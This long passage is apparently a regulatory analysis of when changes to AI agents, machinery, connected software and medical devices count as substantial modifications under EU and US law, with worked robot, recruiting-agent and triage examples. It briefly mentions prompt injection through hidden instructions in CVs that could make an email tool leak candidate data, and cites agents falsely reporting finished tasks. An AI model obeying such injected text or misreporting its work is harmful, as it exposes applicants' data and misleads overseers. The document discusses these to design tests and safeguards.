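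Under Article 18, a person or company that carries out a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer. They must put the machine through the applicable conformity assessment and declare, on their sole responsibility, that the machine complies. If the machine is part of a larger installation, they are responsible only for that machine, provided the risk assessment shows that the change doesn't affect the safety of the rest. Private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

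Importers and distributors face a much lower threshold. Under Article 17, they become manufacturers as soon as they modify a product in a way that means compliance "might be affected", with no condition about guards. This wording is close to "may affect" in recital 128 of the AI Act. Parliament and Council put both tests into the same law, so they evidently saw a difference between asking whether a change might affect compliance and asking whether it makes protection necessary.

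### Example: a warehouse robot gains control of its speed

Suppose a robot carries crates through warehouse aisles where people also walk. A planning agent decides which crate the robot fetches and which route it takes. The robot always travels at 1 metre per second. A laser scanner feeds a separate safety controller, which stops the robot when anything comes within 1.2 metres. The manufacturer assessed the robot in this form.

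The manufacturer now gives the agent a tool for setting the travel speed, so that urgent orders arrive sooner. Whether the scanner still protects people depends on how far the robot travels before it stops:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 0.8 metres to stop at its original speed. Doubling the speed more than triples this distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A real calculation would add allowances for factors such as worn brakes and measurement error.

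| What the new tool allows | Stopping distance at top speed | Do the existing guards suffice? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 m/s | 1.08 m | Yes, the scanner reacts at 1.2 m | No |
| Up to 2 m/s | 2.6 m | No, the robot needs a longer-range scanner and changes to the safety controller | Yes |
| Up to 2 m/s, on a robot that the manufacturer equipped and assessed for this speed from the start | 2.6 m | Yes, this scanner reacts at 3 m | No |
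| Any speed the agent requests, but a separate limiter, already part of the assessed robot, holds it to 1.2 m/s | 1.08 m | Yes | No |

In the first case the safety margin shrinks from 40 to 12 centimetres, so the risk arguably rises, but nobody needs to add protection. In the last case a request from the agent for 10 metres per second would have no effect. The assessor can therefore concentrate on the highest speed that the hardware and the safety controller permit, and doesn't need to predict which speeds the agent will choose, which is much harder.

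The answer is less certain if the original scanner can already see three metres and only its settings need to change. The manufacturer would then modify the safety control system without adding a device, while the definition refers to "the addition of guards or protective devices". The Regulation's definition of a safety component includes software, which supports the argument that a new software function can be a protective device, but a changed setting is a weaker case. Still, the rule's purpose favours treating the change as substantial, because people in the aisle would depend on a protective function that nobody had assessed at that range.

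The modification is also substantial if a fully loaded robot might tip over in a bend at 2 metres per second and needs a wider base, however good the scanner is. If the warehouse operator's own engineers add the tool, the operator becomes the robot's manufacturer under Article 18, but not the manufacturer of the conveyor next to the robot if the risk assessment shows that the conveyor's safety is unaffected.

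A new tool for a robot's route-planning agent can substantially modify the robot whether or not the agent counts as safety equipment, because the Machinery Regulation's test applies to the whole machine. The agent probably doesn't perform a safety function, since planning routes is optimisation. Recital 7 of the Digital Omnibus limits safety functions to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, and excludes systems meant solely for automation or performance optimisation.

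### What the Digital Omnibus changed for machinery

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to products under Section A alongside the product's own law, while for products under Section B, the AI requirements have to come through that law. The Digital Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. As EUROGIP explains, the manufacturer of a machine with an AI safety component should therefore no longer need separate conformity assessments for the component under the AI Act and for the complete machine.

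The Commission must adopt a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2028 to add the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus obliges it to ensure "that the relevant requirements are reflected", presumably those in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use standards or common specifications adopted under the AI Act and be presumed to conform with the machinery requirements those documents cover. The Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

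EUROGIP describes an act that carries over technical requirements, and mentions no change to the definition of substantial modification. If Article 3(16) stays as it is, the definition will be a poor match for those requirements. Suppose the robot's scanner is replaced by a camera system with an AI model that recognises people, and the manufacturer later retrains that model. If the new version misses crouching people more often, the AI Act's test would probably be met, because accuracy is one of its requirements. The machinery test would be met only if the change also created a need for a new protective device or a measure for stability or strength. If the manufacturer could fix the problem by retraining the model again, the change might not count as substantial under that test. A change that affected only data quality or logging would even more clearly fall outside the definition.

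The Commission could deal with this in the delegated act, if its powers extend that far. Otherwise manufacturers will have to meet AI requirements, but changes that affect compliance with those requirements often won't trigger a reassessment.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act treats software updates

The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Article 3(30) defines a substantial modification as a change that affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. This definition is very close to the AI Act's, apart from the type of requirement.

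The Commission's guidance on these words is therefore the closest thing to an official reading of the AI Act's wording. The Commission released a draft in March 2026 and the final version on 27 July, with 67 examples according to its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding, and the Commission states in the draft that it does not apply to other EU laws, so an agent provider can cite it to support an argument but cannot rely on it as authority.

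Article 3(30) contains no exception for planned changes, but the European Commission reads one into it using recital 39. Under that recital, as reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 39*, a software update is substantial if it changes the nature of the hazard, raises the level of cybersecurity risk, or modifies the intended purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in the initial risk assessment. The Commission also applies the idea of foresight to risk, so that an update that adds risk is not substantial if the manufacturer considered that risk in its original assessment and took measures against it.

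To judge whether an update adds risk, the Commission suggests that manufacturers check whether it:

- introduces new routes for threats, such as interfaces, communication channels or external dependencies
- enables new attack scenarios, meaning new ways to gain access to, manipulate or misuse the product or its data
- changes the likelihood of attacks that the manufacturer had already identified, for instance because they now take less skill
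- changes the potential impact of those attacks, for instance because they expose more data or are harder to contain

These factors come from the draft, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports essentially the same ones from the final version. If none of them applies, the update is probably not substantial. If any does, the manufacturer should reassess the risks and check whether the product still meets the requirements and whether the original assessment covered the new risk.

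#### Two monitoring systems with opposite results

Two of the draft's examples describe almost the same technical change. In one, a manufacturer sells a dashboard that collects data from machines and displays trends and alerts. A later version can also adjust the machines' settings and restart them after a fault. The Commission considers this a substantial modification because the product's purpose has changed from monitoring machines to controlling them, and this change was not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

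In the other example, a production monitoring system also starts with read-only dashboards. Its automated control features already exist but are switched off. The manufacturer's original risk assessment explicitly covers switching them on, the cybersecurity risks of automated control, and safeguards such as an operator override and fail-safe states. When a later update activates the features together with those safeguards, the Commission does not consider the update a substantial modification.

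Users of both products move from reading data to controlling machines. The difference is the work the manufacturer did beforehand. This is encouraging for providers of agents, who often add the ability to act to a system that could previously only read. But to benefit, a provider would have to do as much as the second manufacturer, which had assessed a particular function with particular safeguards and activated it as assessed.

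#### Small features and security fixes

The size of an update does not determine whether it is a substantial modification. The draft guidance treats a "remember me" login as substantial if it stores login tokens on the user's device and the manufacturer had not considered that someone might steal them. It treats a new diagnostics feature the same way because the feature exports sensitive operating data without encryption. The risk consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) confirms that the test in the final guidance is also the effect on cybersecurity risk, not the size of the change.

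Security updates usually fall below the threshold because their purpose is to reduce risk. Fixing a flaw that lets attackers bypass a login, for example, is clearly not substantial. But in one of the draft's examples, a manufacturer replaces a weak encryption mechanism with one that relies on another company's service to manage the keys. The Commission considers this substantial despite the good intention, because the product now depends on an outside party and its data flows have changed. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance adds that a security update can be substantial if it materially alters data flows or adds interfaces reachable from outside, and the manufacturer did not foresee these changes. By the same reasoning, connecting an agent to an outside service that filters malicious instructions might be substantial, even though the service is meant to make the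 agent safer.

#### How far the new duties reach

If a company substantially modifies another manufacturer's product without affecting the cybersecurity of the whole, the final guidance limits the company's obligations and the new conformity assessment to the modified part, Addleshaw Goddard reports. The original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest. But a company that assembles components into a new product under its own name becomes the manufacturer of the whole product.

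The Commission also narrowed its rule for older products. Under the draft, a manufacturer that substantially modified a product from before 11 December 2027 had to make the whole product comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, objected during the consultation that a security update could trigger obligations for an entire product. In the final version, only the substantially modified part has to comply. The law firm Orrick reads the final version the same way in its summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The AI Act has no comparable relief for older high-risk systems.

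### What carries over to agents

The Cyber Resilience Act may not apply to the recruiting agent directly, because it generally doesn't cover software that runs on the provider's servers and that customers only reach through a browser. But the Commission's factors suit tools well, because a tool is a new connection between the model and something outside it. The email sender opens an outbound channel, which makes it possible to steal candidates' data through instructions hidden in a CV. Such an attack takes little skill, since anyone can apply for a job. Before the change, a manipulated CV could at worst produce a wrong score on a recruiter's screen, but now it can cause a data breach. The provider could call the change foreseen only if its original risk assessment already covered all of this.

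A useful practical question from the machinery test is whether the safeguards that the provider assessed are still enough. An email sender that works without approval bypasses the recruiter's review, which is the recruiting agent's main safeguard. Restoring protection would require an approval step in the software that runs the tools, much as the faster robot requires a new scanner and a modified safety controller. If that software already blocked every outgoing message until a recruiter released it, and the provider had assessed this, the new tool would resemble the robot with the speed limiter. Telling the model to ask first would be a poor substitute because the model may not follow the instruction.

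However, the need for new protection does not fit the AI Act as a legal threshold. Parliament and Council included that condition in the Machinery Regulation in 2023 but left it out of the AI Act a year later. The Blue Guide does not include it either. A provider could not justify a decision not to reassess an agent by showing only that it needed no additional safeguards.

Both tests also miss harms that matter under the AI Act, which protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Suppose the recruiting company retrains its scoring function and older applicants start to receive lower scores. The cybersecurity factors do not cover this harm because no attacker is involved. The machinery test fits poorly too, because there is no physical injury and it is hard to say what a guard against the harm would be. A provider that applied either test unchanged would overlook the most likely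 way for a recruiting system to hurt people.

The Cyber Resilience Act guidance is more helpful on the forty employers who each configure the recruiting agent differently. According to Orrick, the final version treats variants of a software product as distinct products if their components, configurations or enabled functions differ. Manufacturers may reuse risk assessments across a family of similar products if the differences do not affect cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the conditions for reuse remain unclear. Under the same approach, an agent provider could use the same evidence for two employers' versions that differ only in the calendar of public holidays.

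Changes to the warehouse robot can also raise questions about rights. Suppose its planning agent gained a tool that recorded how quickly each worker cleared the aisle and reported the slowest to a manager. The robot would be no more dangerous and would need no new guard, so the change would not be substantial under the machinery test. Under the AI Act, however, monitoring and evaluating workers' performance is itself a high-risk use. Moving machinery to Section B should not change that, because this classification depends on the agent's purpose, not on the machine it runs.

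## How medical device law sorts software changes

Manufacturers have updated the software in medical devices for decades, and regulators have had to decide which updates need another review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its first guidance on changes to cleared devices in 1997. EU and US regulators now have flowcharts and long lists of examples for these decisions, more detailed than anything yet available under the AI Act. The FDA can also approve future changes in advance.

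### When a notified body must approve a change

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes from I to III. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a notified body.

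For class III devices, the notified body usually examines the technical documentation of each device and issues a certificate for it. Annex IX of the Regulation then requires the manufacturer to report any planned change that could affect the device's safety and performance or the conditions prescribed for its use, and to get the notified body's approval. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate.

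For most class IIa and IIb devices, the notified body instead approves the manufacturer's quality management system and examines the documentation of a sample of devices. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about any planned substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices the system covers. The study *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that the device rules have no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". They handle changes mainly through quality management and the notified body's oversight.

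Unlike the provider of the recruiting agent, a class III manufacturer needs an outside decision before it makes the change. That decision can also be less drastic than a finding of substantial modification under the AI Act, since a supplement takes less work than a new assessment. But Annex IX makes no exception for changes the manufacturer planned from the start.

### The separate test for older devices

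The best-known European examples of software changes come from a different rule, Article 120 of the Medical Device Regulation. The Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021, but Article 120 lets manufacturers keep selling many devices certified under the earlier directives until December 2027 or December 2028, depending on the type of device. A device loses this permission earlier if the manufacturer makes a "significant change" to its design or intended purpose.

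*Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), usually cited as MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1, explains which changes count as significant. It comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which has representatives from all member states and whose guidance is not binding. A manufacturer that makes a significant change can no longer sell the device under the old certificate. Because notified bodies may not issue new certificates under the old directives, the manufacturer must get the device certified under the current Regulation.

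The test therefore determines whether a device may keep a certificate from an earlier law. It does not determine whether a notified body must review a change. The guidance expressly leaves that procedure out, and a notified body may have to verify even a non-significant change. CERRE suggests the guidance's combination of examples and a flowchart as a model for future AI Act guidance, but the guidance was not written for the AI Act, so any use of it for AI agents is an analogy.

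The software branch of the flowchart consists of five questions:

- Is there a new operating system or component, or a major change to one?
- Is there a new or modified architecture or database structure, or a changed algorithm?
- Does a closed-loop algorithm, which acts on its own measurements, replace input that a user had to provide?
- Is there a new user interface, medical feature, channel of interoperability (a new way of exchanging data with other devices or software) or presentation of data?
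- Does the change make the balance of benefits and risks worse?

A single yes makes the change significant. The examples in the text show how MDCG applies these questions.

| What changes | Not significant | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Routine updates of Windows, iOS or Android | A move from Linux to Windows, or a new version that forces changes to the device's software |
| Algorithm | A change that leaves diagnosis and treatment as they were | A change that affects how the device works or is controlled and may alter diagnosis or therapy |
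| User interface | New colours, languages or layout | A touchscreen instead of a keyboard, or medical data in a new format |
| Functions | Printing, a barcode reader, less delay | A medical feature that may change the diagnosis or therapy |
| Connections | No example | Wireless communication with glucose monitors |
| Corrections | Bug fixes that restore the original specification, security updates | No example |

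The examples of non-significant changes apply only if the change does not worsen the balance of benefits and risks. Improving that balance does not make a significant change non-significant, so a touchscreen is a significant change even if it prevents typing errors. The list is easy to use because a manufacturer can often classify a change before testing it, but a device can lose its old certificate because of some improvements.

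The entry on algorithms causes the most trouble for AI. The flowchart covers any change to an algorithm, which would probably include retraining a diagnostic model. The text is narrower, so a manufacturer could argue that retraining changes some diagnoses but not the device's operating principle or controls. A version of the list for AI would have to settle whether retraining counts, since it is one of the most common changes.

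Other entries apply quite well to agents. Adding an email tool gives the recruiting agent a new channel to the outside, and removing the recruiter's approval resembles replacing required user input. But the guidance covers safety and clinical performance, and it has no example of a change that leaves a device equally safe but treats one group of people worse.

### When a US manufacturer must submit a change

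Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use.

For software, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns the first of these conditions into a series of questions:

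1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or the device? If so, the manufacturer documents it and probably needs no new 510(k).
2. Does it only return the device to the specifications of the most recently cleared version? Again, documentation is probably enough.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version does not effectively control, or does it require a new or modified safeguard against such harm? If so, a new 510(k) is likely to be necessary.
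4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications that are directly tied to the intended use? This too probably requires a new 510(k).

Two of the FDA's examples concern the same surgical robot, which stops its instrument if its sensors' readings disagree by too much. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms. It needs a new 510(k) if it allows the tip of the instrument to move further before the robot stops, even though it analyzed the wider limit and found it safe. Improving the calculation while keeping the old limit does not require a new 510(k) under the third question.

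In another example, laboratory staff must check sample identification numbers for invalid characters by hand. The manufacturer then updates the analyser to detect these samples and withhold their results automatically. The FDA expects a new 510(k) because the change modifies a safeguard whose failure could lead to lost or incorrect results, even though the manual check was adequate and the automatic one is presumably more reliable. Agents often take over checks that people used to make, and by this reasoning a provider would have to submit such a change even if it expected fewer mistakes.

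#### Improvements, tests and small steps

A software change can require a new 510(k) whether it improves or reduces a device's safety or effectiveness. For example, a more sensitive algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms needs one because it changes diagnostic performance. The US rule covers only changes that "could significantly" affect safety or effectiveness, however, which puts it close to the middle reading of "affected" in the AI Act.

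A manufacturer needs to submit a new 510(k) if its risk assessment concludes that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if every routine test succeeds. If it decides not to submit and testing then produces unexpected results, it should reconsider that decision. The FDA also notes that traditional statistics cannot establish the probability of a software failure, because such failures tend to be systematic. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone.

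The guidance also covers cumulative changes. A manufacturer must compare each new version with the most recently cleared device, not with the previous version. Suppose the recruiting agent gains a tool for sending fixed confirmation messages that a recruiter approves. Two months later it is allowed to write the messages itself, and two months after that it is allowed to send them without approval. Each step looks modest compared with the one before, but together they turn an agent that could only read files into one that contacts candidates on its own. The AI Act has no explicit rule on cumulative changes, though its reference to the initial conformity assessment supports the same comparison.

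### Approving changes in advance

Under these rules, a manufacturer that retrains its model every few months might need a new submission each time. The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress authorised it in a 2022 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission.

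FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. It also specifies whether software or people will put the change into effect, how often, and whether all devices will get the same version or each site its own.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance, and the tests compare the new version with both the original device and the latest version.
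- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The FDA reissued the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025 and lists it as final on its website. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all three main routes to the US market, including premarket approval for the riskiest devices. The three parts are the same.

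#### What may go in a plan

The FDA recommends that changes be few, specific and testable by the manufacturer. Three types may qualify. The first is an improvement in measured performance after retraining on new data of the same kind. The second is the addition of new input sources or compatible equipment, such as another make of scanner. The third covers some changes in use, such as a version optimised for a group of patients the device was already meant to serve.

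A plan may not take the device outside its intended use. The FDA also believes it would have difficulty judging in advance most changes to the "indications for use", which specify the condition and the patients a device is for. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that the 2025 guidance gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

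One of the FDA's examples is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Its plan allows use on more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software performs as well as before. The manufacturer may add two phones that meet both conditions. It may not switch to heat-sensing cameras, because the plan does not mention them, or offer a version directly to patients, because the plan does not address the new risks.

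Retraining can also produce an ability that nobody planned. In another example, the manufacturer of a patient monitoring system retrains its model to detect deteriorating patients more reliably. Tests show the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the model can now also predict deterioration before it starts. The manufacturer needs a new submission if it wants to advertise the new ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Similarly, a new model may let an agent use its existing tools in ways that the old performance tests do not measure.

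The manufacturer must also follow the protocol. In an example about ventilator settings, the planned change was allowed, but the manufacturer needed a new submission because it had to judge the results against a different reference standard. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and changing the plan usually requires FDA review.

#### How manufacturers use these plans

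*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The developers retrained the system under a plan from its original US authorisation. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers checked that the new version performed no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

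Most manufacturers of AI devices still do not use such plans, according to a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues that Eglovitch (2026) reported in May in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues call this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. The vendor IntuitionLabs repeats a second-hand figure consistent with this finding, that 10.2% of new AI clearances included such plans by 2025. One plausible reason is that, before selling a device, a manufacturer must already know in some detail what it will change and how it will test the change.

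### How the device rules and the AI Act fit together

The Digital Omnibus left medical devices in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so a high-risk AI device must comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. The notified body checks both in one procedure, and the manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation. In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives set up under the AI Act, published joint questions and answers (MDCG 2025-6) that treat the two laws as complementary.

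The AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation set different thresholds for changes, even when a single procedure covers both. If a manufacturer includes planned retraining of a class III diagnostic model in its initial assessment, the retraining is not a substantial modification under the AI Act. It still needs the notified body's approval under the Medical Device Regulation if it could affect safety or performance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also notes that the AI Act does not specify how much detail a manufacturer must give about planned changes.

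In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would narrow this gap. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the revision would introduce predetermined change control plans similar to the American ones, allowing manufacturers to make defined changes to a certified device without a new authorisation. The article finds that the current regulatory burden often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose AI model stays fixed, even as patients and clinical practice change. It predicts only limited relief, because developers of innovative devices often cannot foresee their changes when they apply.

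The proposal would also move medical devices to Section B, alongside machinery. Until Parliament and the Council adopt the revision, a European manufacturer can plan a change under the AI Act but may still have to wait for its notified body.

### Example: a triage assistant gains a tool for ordering tests

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI assistant that reads patients' records and vital signs and suggests who should be seen first. A nurse makes the decision. The assistant has a class III certificate in the EU and a 510(k) clearance in the US. The manufacturer then adds a tool that places orders for blood tests and scans in the hospital's ordering system, either with a clinician confirming every order or, in another version, with the assistant sending orders by itself.

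Under the Medical Device Regulation, both versions need the notified body's approval because they could affect safety. An order in the wrong patient's record could lead to an unnecessary scan, and staff who come to rely on the assistant may not notice that it has failed to order a vital test. The notified body might accept a supplement to the certificate for the version with confirmation, but it would have more reason to demand a new assessment of the version without confirmation.

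If the assistant were an older device under Article 120, both versions would be significant changes according to MDCG's flowchart. The assistant has only received data so far, so the link for placing orders is a new channel of interoperability. The version without confirmation might also count as a closed loop if the assistant reads the results, changes the patient's priority and orders further tests without anyone stepping in. Sending a single order is probably not enough.

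In the US, going from suggesting priorities to ordering tests looks like a major change in intended use, which alone requires a new 510(k). The manufacturer could argue that ordering routine tests is part of triage. It would then have to answer the software questions, and the third would still require a new 510(k), because a wrong or missing order can cause serious harm and the cleared version, which could not order anything, has no safeguard against this. The confirmation step does not change that result, since the FDA assesses the risk before new safeguards reduce it. If a change makes a new safeguard necessary, that is also a reason to submit.

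The result is similar under the AI Act if the initial assessment did not cover the tool. The assistant now does more than advise on priority, and the version without confirmation also weakens human oversight. Annex III also lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the assistant would be high-risk even if it were not a medical device.

The EU and US tests would give different results for a less drastic tool. Suppose the assistant gains a wireless connection to a new brand of monitor that supplies the same vital signs as before. New wireless connections are on MDCG's list of significant changes, with no exception for harmless ones. In the US, the manufacturer might only have to document the change. The FDA gives the example of a patient monitor whose software is updated to recognise a new version of an oxygen sensor. A new 510(k) is probably unnecessary because the measurements and clinical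 functions stay the same. MDCG's list is easier to apply here, but the FDA's risk-based questions give a more sensible result.

Planning for the ordering tool from the start would avoid a new assessment under the AI Act, provided the initial assessment had covered the tool. A US plan could probably not include the tool, because the device has to stay within its intended use. The current EU device rules would require the notified body's approval even if the tool had been planned.

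### A permitted update that makes another system worse

All these tests apply to one product at a time. In CERRE's hospital example, the recalibrated surgical risk model is one of four high-risk AI systems from different vendors that pass results to each other. Each has its own conformity assessment and works acceptably by itself.

- System A estimates a patient's risk of major complications, and of dying within 30 days, before an operation.
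- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches for deterioration on the ward. It raises the alarm sooner for patients in System A's high-risk class and later for the others, so that staff do not face too many false alarms.
- System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, using System C's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

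System A's planned recalibration can cause harm even though it makes scores for elderly patients more accurate. Suppose a risk score of 5% or higher puts a patient in the high-risk class, and the recalibration lowers an 80-year-old woman's score from 6% to 4%, which is closer to her true risk. She moves to the lower class, and System C now waits for worse vital signs before it alerts a nurse.

System C's maker had chosen that later alarm for patients the old model rated as low-risk. Those patients were, on average, healthier than the group that now includes this woman. The alarm may therefore come too late for her, and System D may in turn underestimate her need for an intensive care bed.

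System A's vendor had planned the update and the other three systems have not changed, so probably none of the four makers has a substantial modification to assess. If System A's certificate requires the notified body to approve the recalibration, the body will review only System A. An American plan would have the same gap, because its tests cover the device the manufacturer is updating and not another company's software that reads the results.

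Other duties may fill part of this gap. CERRE points to the supplier agreements under Article 25(4) of the AI Act and to Article 72, which requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems, where relevant, as part of post-market monitoring. But if the hospital connected the systems itself, System A's vendor may not know that System C uses its scores, and the two vendors may have no contract.

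The hospital is best placed to know about all the connections. It could ask System A's vendor to announce any update that moves many patients between risk classes, and keep sending the old scores to System C until System C's maker has tested the new ones. If the maker then adjusts System C's alarm thresholds, it changes its own device and must judge whether that change needs approval.

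## Recording the assessed baseline and planning changes in advance

Every test so far compares a changed system with an earlier one. Under the AI Act, the earlier system is the one the provider assessed, so the provider must be able to show, perhaps years later, exactly what that system was. Suppose the software company recorded in its file only that the recruiting agent has "access to the employer's HR systems". If the company later lets the agent write to those systems, nobody can tell from the file whether the assessment covered write access or only read access.

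### What the record must hold

The record has to cover every part that can change the agent's behaviour, and most of these lie outside the model.

| Part | What to record for the recruiting agent |
|---|---|
| Tools | The two functions that fetch applications and job profiles, with version, supplier and the exact description that the model receives |
| Permissions | Read access only, and the place in the software that enforces this |
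| Model | Supplier, exact version and settings |
| Instructions | The full text, with a version number |
| Memory | What the agent may note, for how long, and who can delete it |
| Approval steps | What the recruiter sees, and what cannot happen until the recruiter decides |
| Test results | Test applications, scores on repeated runs, results by group, date and signature |

The record should include the wording of each tool's description because the model uses it to determine when to call the tool. Rewording the description can change the agent's behaviour even if the tool's code stays the same.

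Recording the model's product name is not enough either. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, points out that the same configuration can behave differently if the supplier changes a model it hosts, the settings drift, or a tool returns different data. The remedies are to pin the model version and settings, save what the tools returned, and regularly run a fixed set of test prompts.

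Each test needs several runs because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the agent scores one application 71, 74 and 69 on three runs, and 66 a year later. With only the first score on file, the company could not tell whether 66 is normal variation or a real change. Nannini and colleagues make the same point about the agent's whole state, and recommend saving its list of tools, its memory and the rules that bind it at set intervals so that somebody can replay what happened.

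### Which duties already require parts of it

Much of this already belongs in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, including software versions, interactions with outside software, any pre-trained systems and third-party tools used in development, the system's architecture, human oversight measures, and dated and signed test reports. It does not name permissions, standing instructions or memory. But the European Commission's *Article 11* also requires the documentation to demonstrate compliance, and it is hard to see how a provider could do that for an agent without describing them.

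Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. A small provider might still want to keep the full record, since it will have to prove that it foresaw a change.

Providers must keep the documentation up to date, but a provider that overwrites the old description every time it adds a tool loses its record of the assessed baseline. It should keep a dated copy of the assessed state and record later changes separately. Annex IV supports this by requiring a description of relevant changes over the system's life, and the Spanish AI agency AESIA has a section on tracking changes in its guideline on technical documentation.

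The automatic logs that Article 12 requires show what the agent did under a given configuration. Each entry should include the tool call, its result and the version of the configuration in force, so that the provider can match a sudden shift in behaviour to a configuration change. The software should write these entries, because an agent's own account of its actions can be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed that they hadn't.

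*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of tool calls and model versions are not enough, because many failures come from how people and systems share work. An entry showing that a recruiter clicked "approve" reveals little about oversight unless the log also shows whether the recruiter opened the application first.

Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but Article 19 requires them to keep logs for at least six months. A company that expects to compare behaviour over several years should therefore save a sample of logs with the baseline. The technical documentation must also include a plan for monitoring the agent after sale. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan, three months before the duties start to apply to the recruiting agent.

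### A change plan for the recruiting agent

The change plan belongs in the same file. Annex IV requires a detailed description of pre-determined changes and of the technical solutions that keep the system compliant after them. The signed test reports must cover these changes too, so during the initial assessment the company has to test a planned tool, at least as a prototype.

The Act sets no format for such a plan. One workable approach is to group tools by what they let the agent do.

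| Category | Limits | Tests | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference information, such as public holidays | Read only, and no candidate data leaves the system | Scores stay within normal variation | Product manager |
| Scheduling | The agent proposes times and the recruiter confirms each booking | The same, plus bookings for the wrong person | Product manager and compliance officer |
| Messages to candidates | Fixed templates, and the recruiter approves each message | The same, plus manipulated CVs and recruiters' ability to spot errors | Independent tester and compliance officer |
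| Rejecting candidates, searching the web for information about them, running code | Outside the plan | The company judges each case separately | Not applicable |

The plan also needs a rule for combinations of tools. Nannini and colleagues report that in February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority adopted a "rule of 2", under which an agent should not combine processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action that affects individuals, unless a human oversees it. The recruiting agent already does the first two, because it reads CVs written by strangers and handles their personal data. Under this rule, any tool that acts on candidates therefore needs a person's approval before it acts.

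#### One entry in full

The entry below covers the email sender. The numbers are illustrative, since the Act sets none.

| Item | Planned change: email sender, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Confirm receipt, invite candidates to interviews, request missing documents |
| Not covered | Rejections, free text, attachments |
| Data | Candidate's name and email address, job title, interview times. The tool cannot read scores |
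| Permission | One message per approval, only to the address in the application |
| Enforcement | The software that runs the tools holds every message until the recruiter releases it |
| Risks considered | Wrong recipient, instructions hidden in a CV, changed scores, recruiters who approve without reading |
| Test 1: scoring | The agent scores 500 reference applications ten times each, with and without the tool. Average scores differ by no more than 1 point out of 100, overall and for each age group and sex |
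| Test 2: manipulation | The agent processes 300 CVs with hidden instructions. No message leaves without approval or goes to another address |
| Test 3: oversight | Twenty recruiters check 50 drafts each, five of them with planted errors, and catch at least 95% of the errors |
| Sign-off | A tester who did not build the tool signs the results, and the compliance officer approves the release |
| Release | Two employers for the first month, then all employers |
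| Monitoring | Weekly count of complaints, wrong recipients and approvals given within two seconds |
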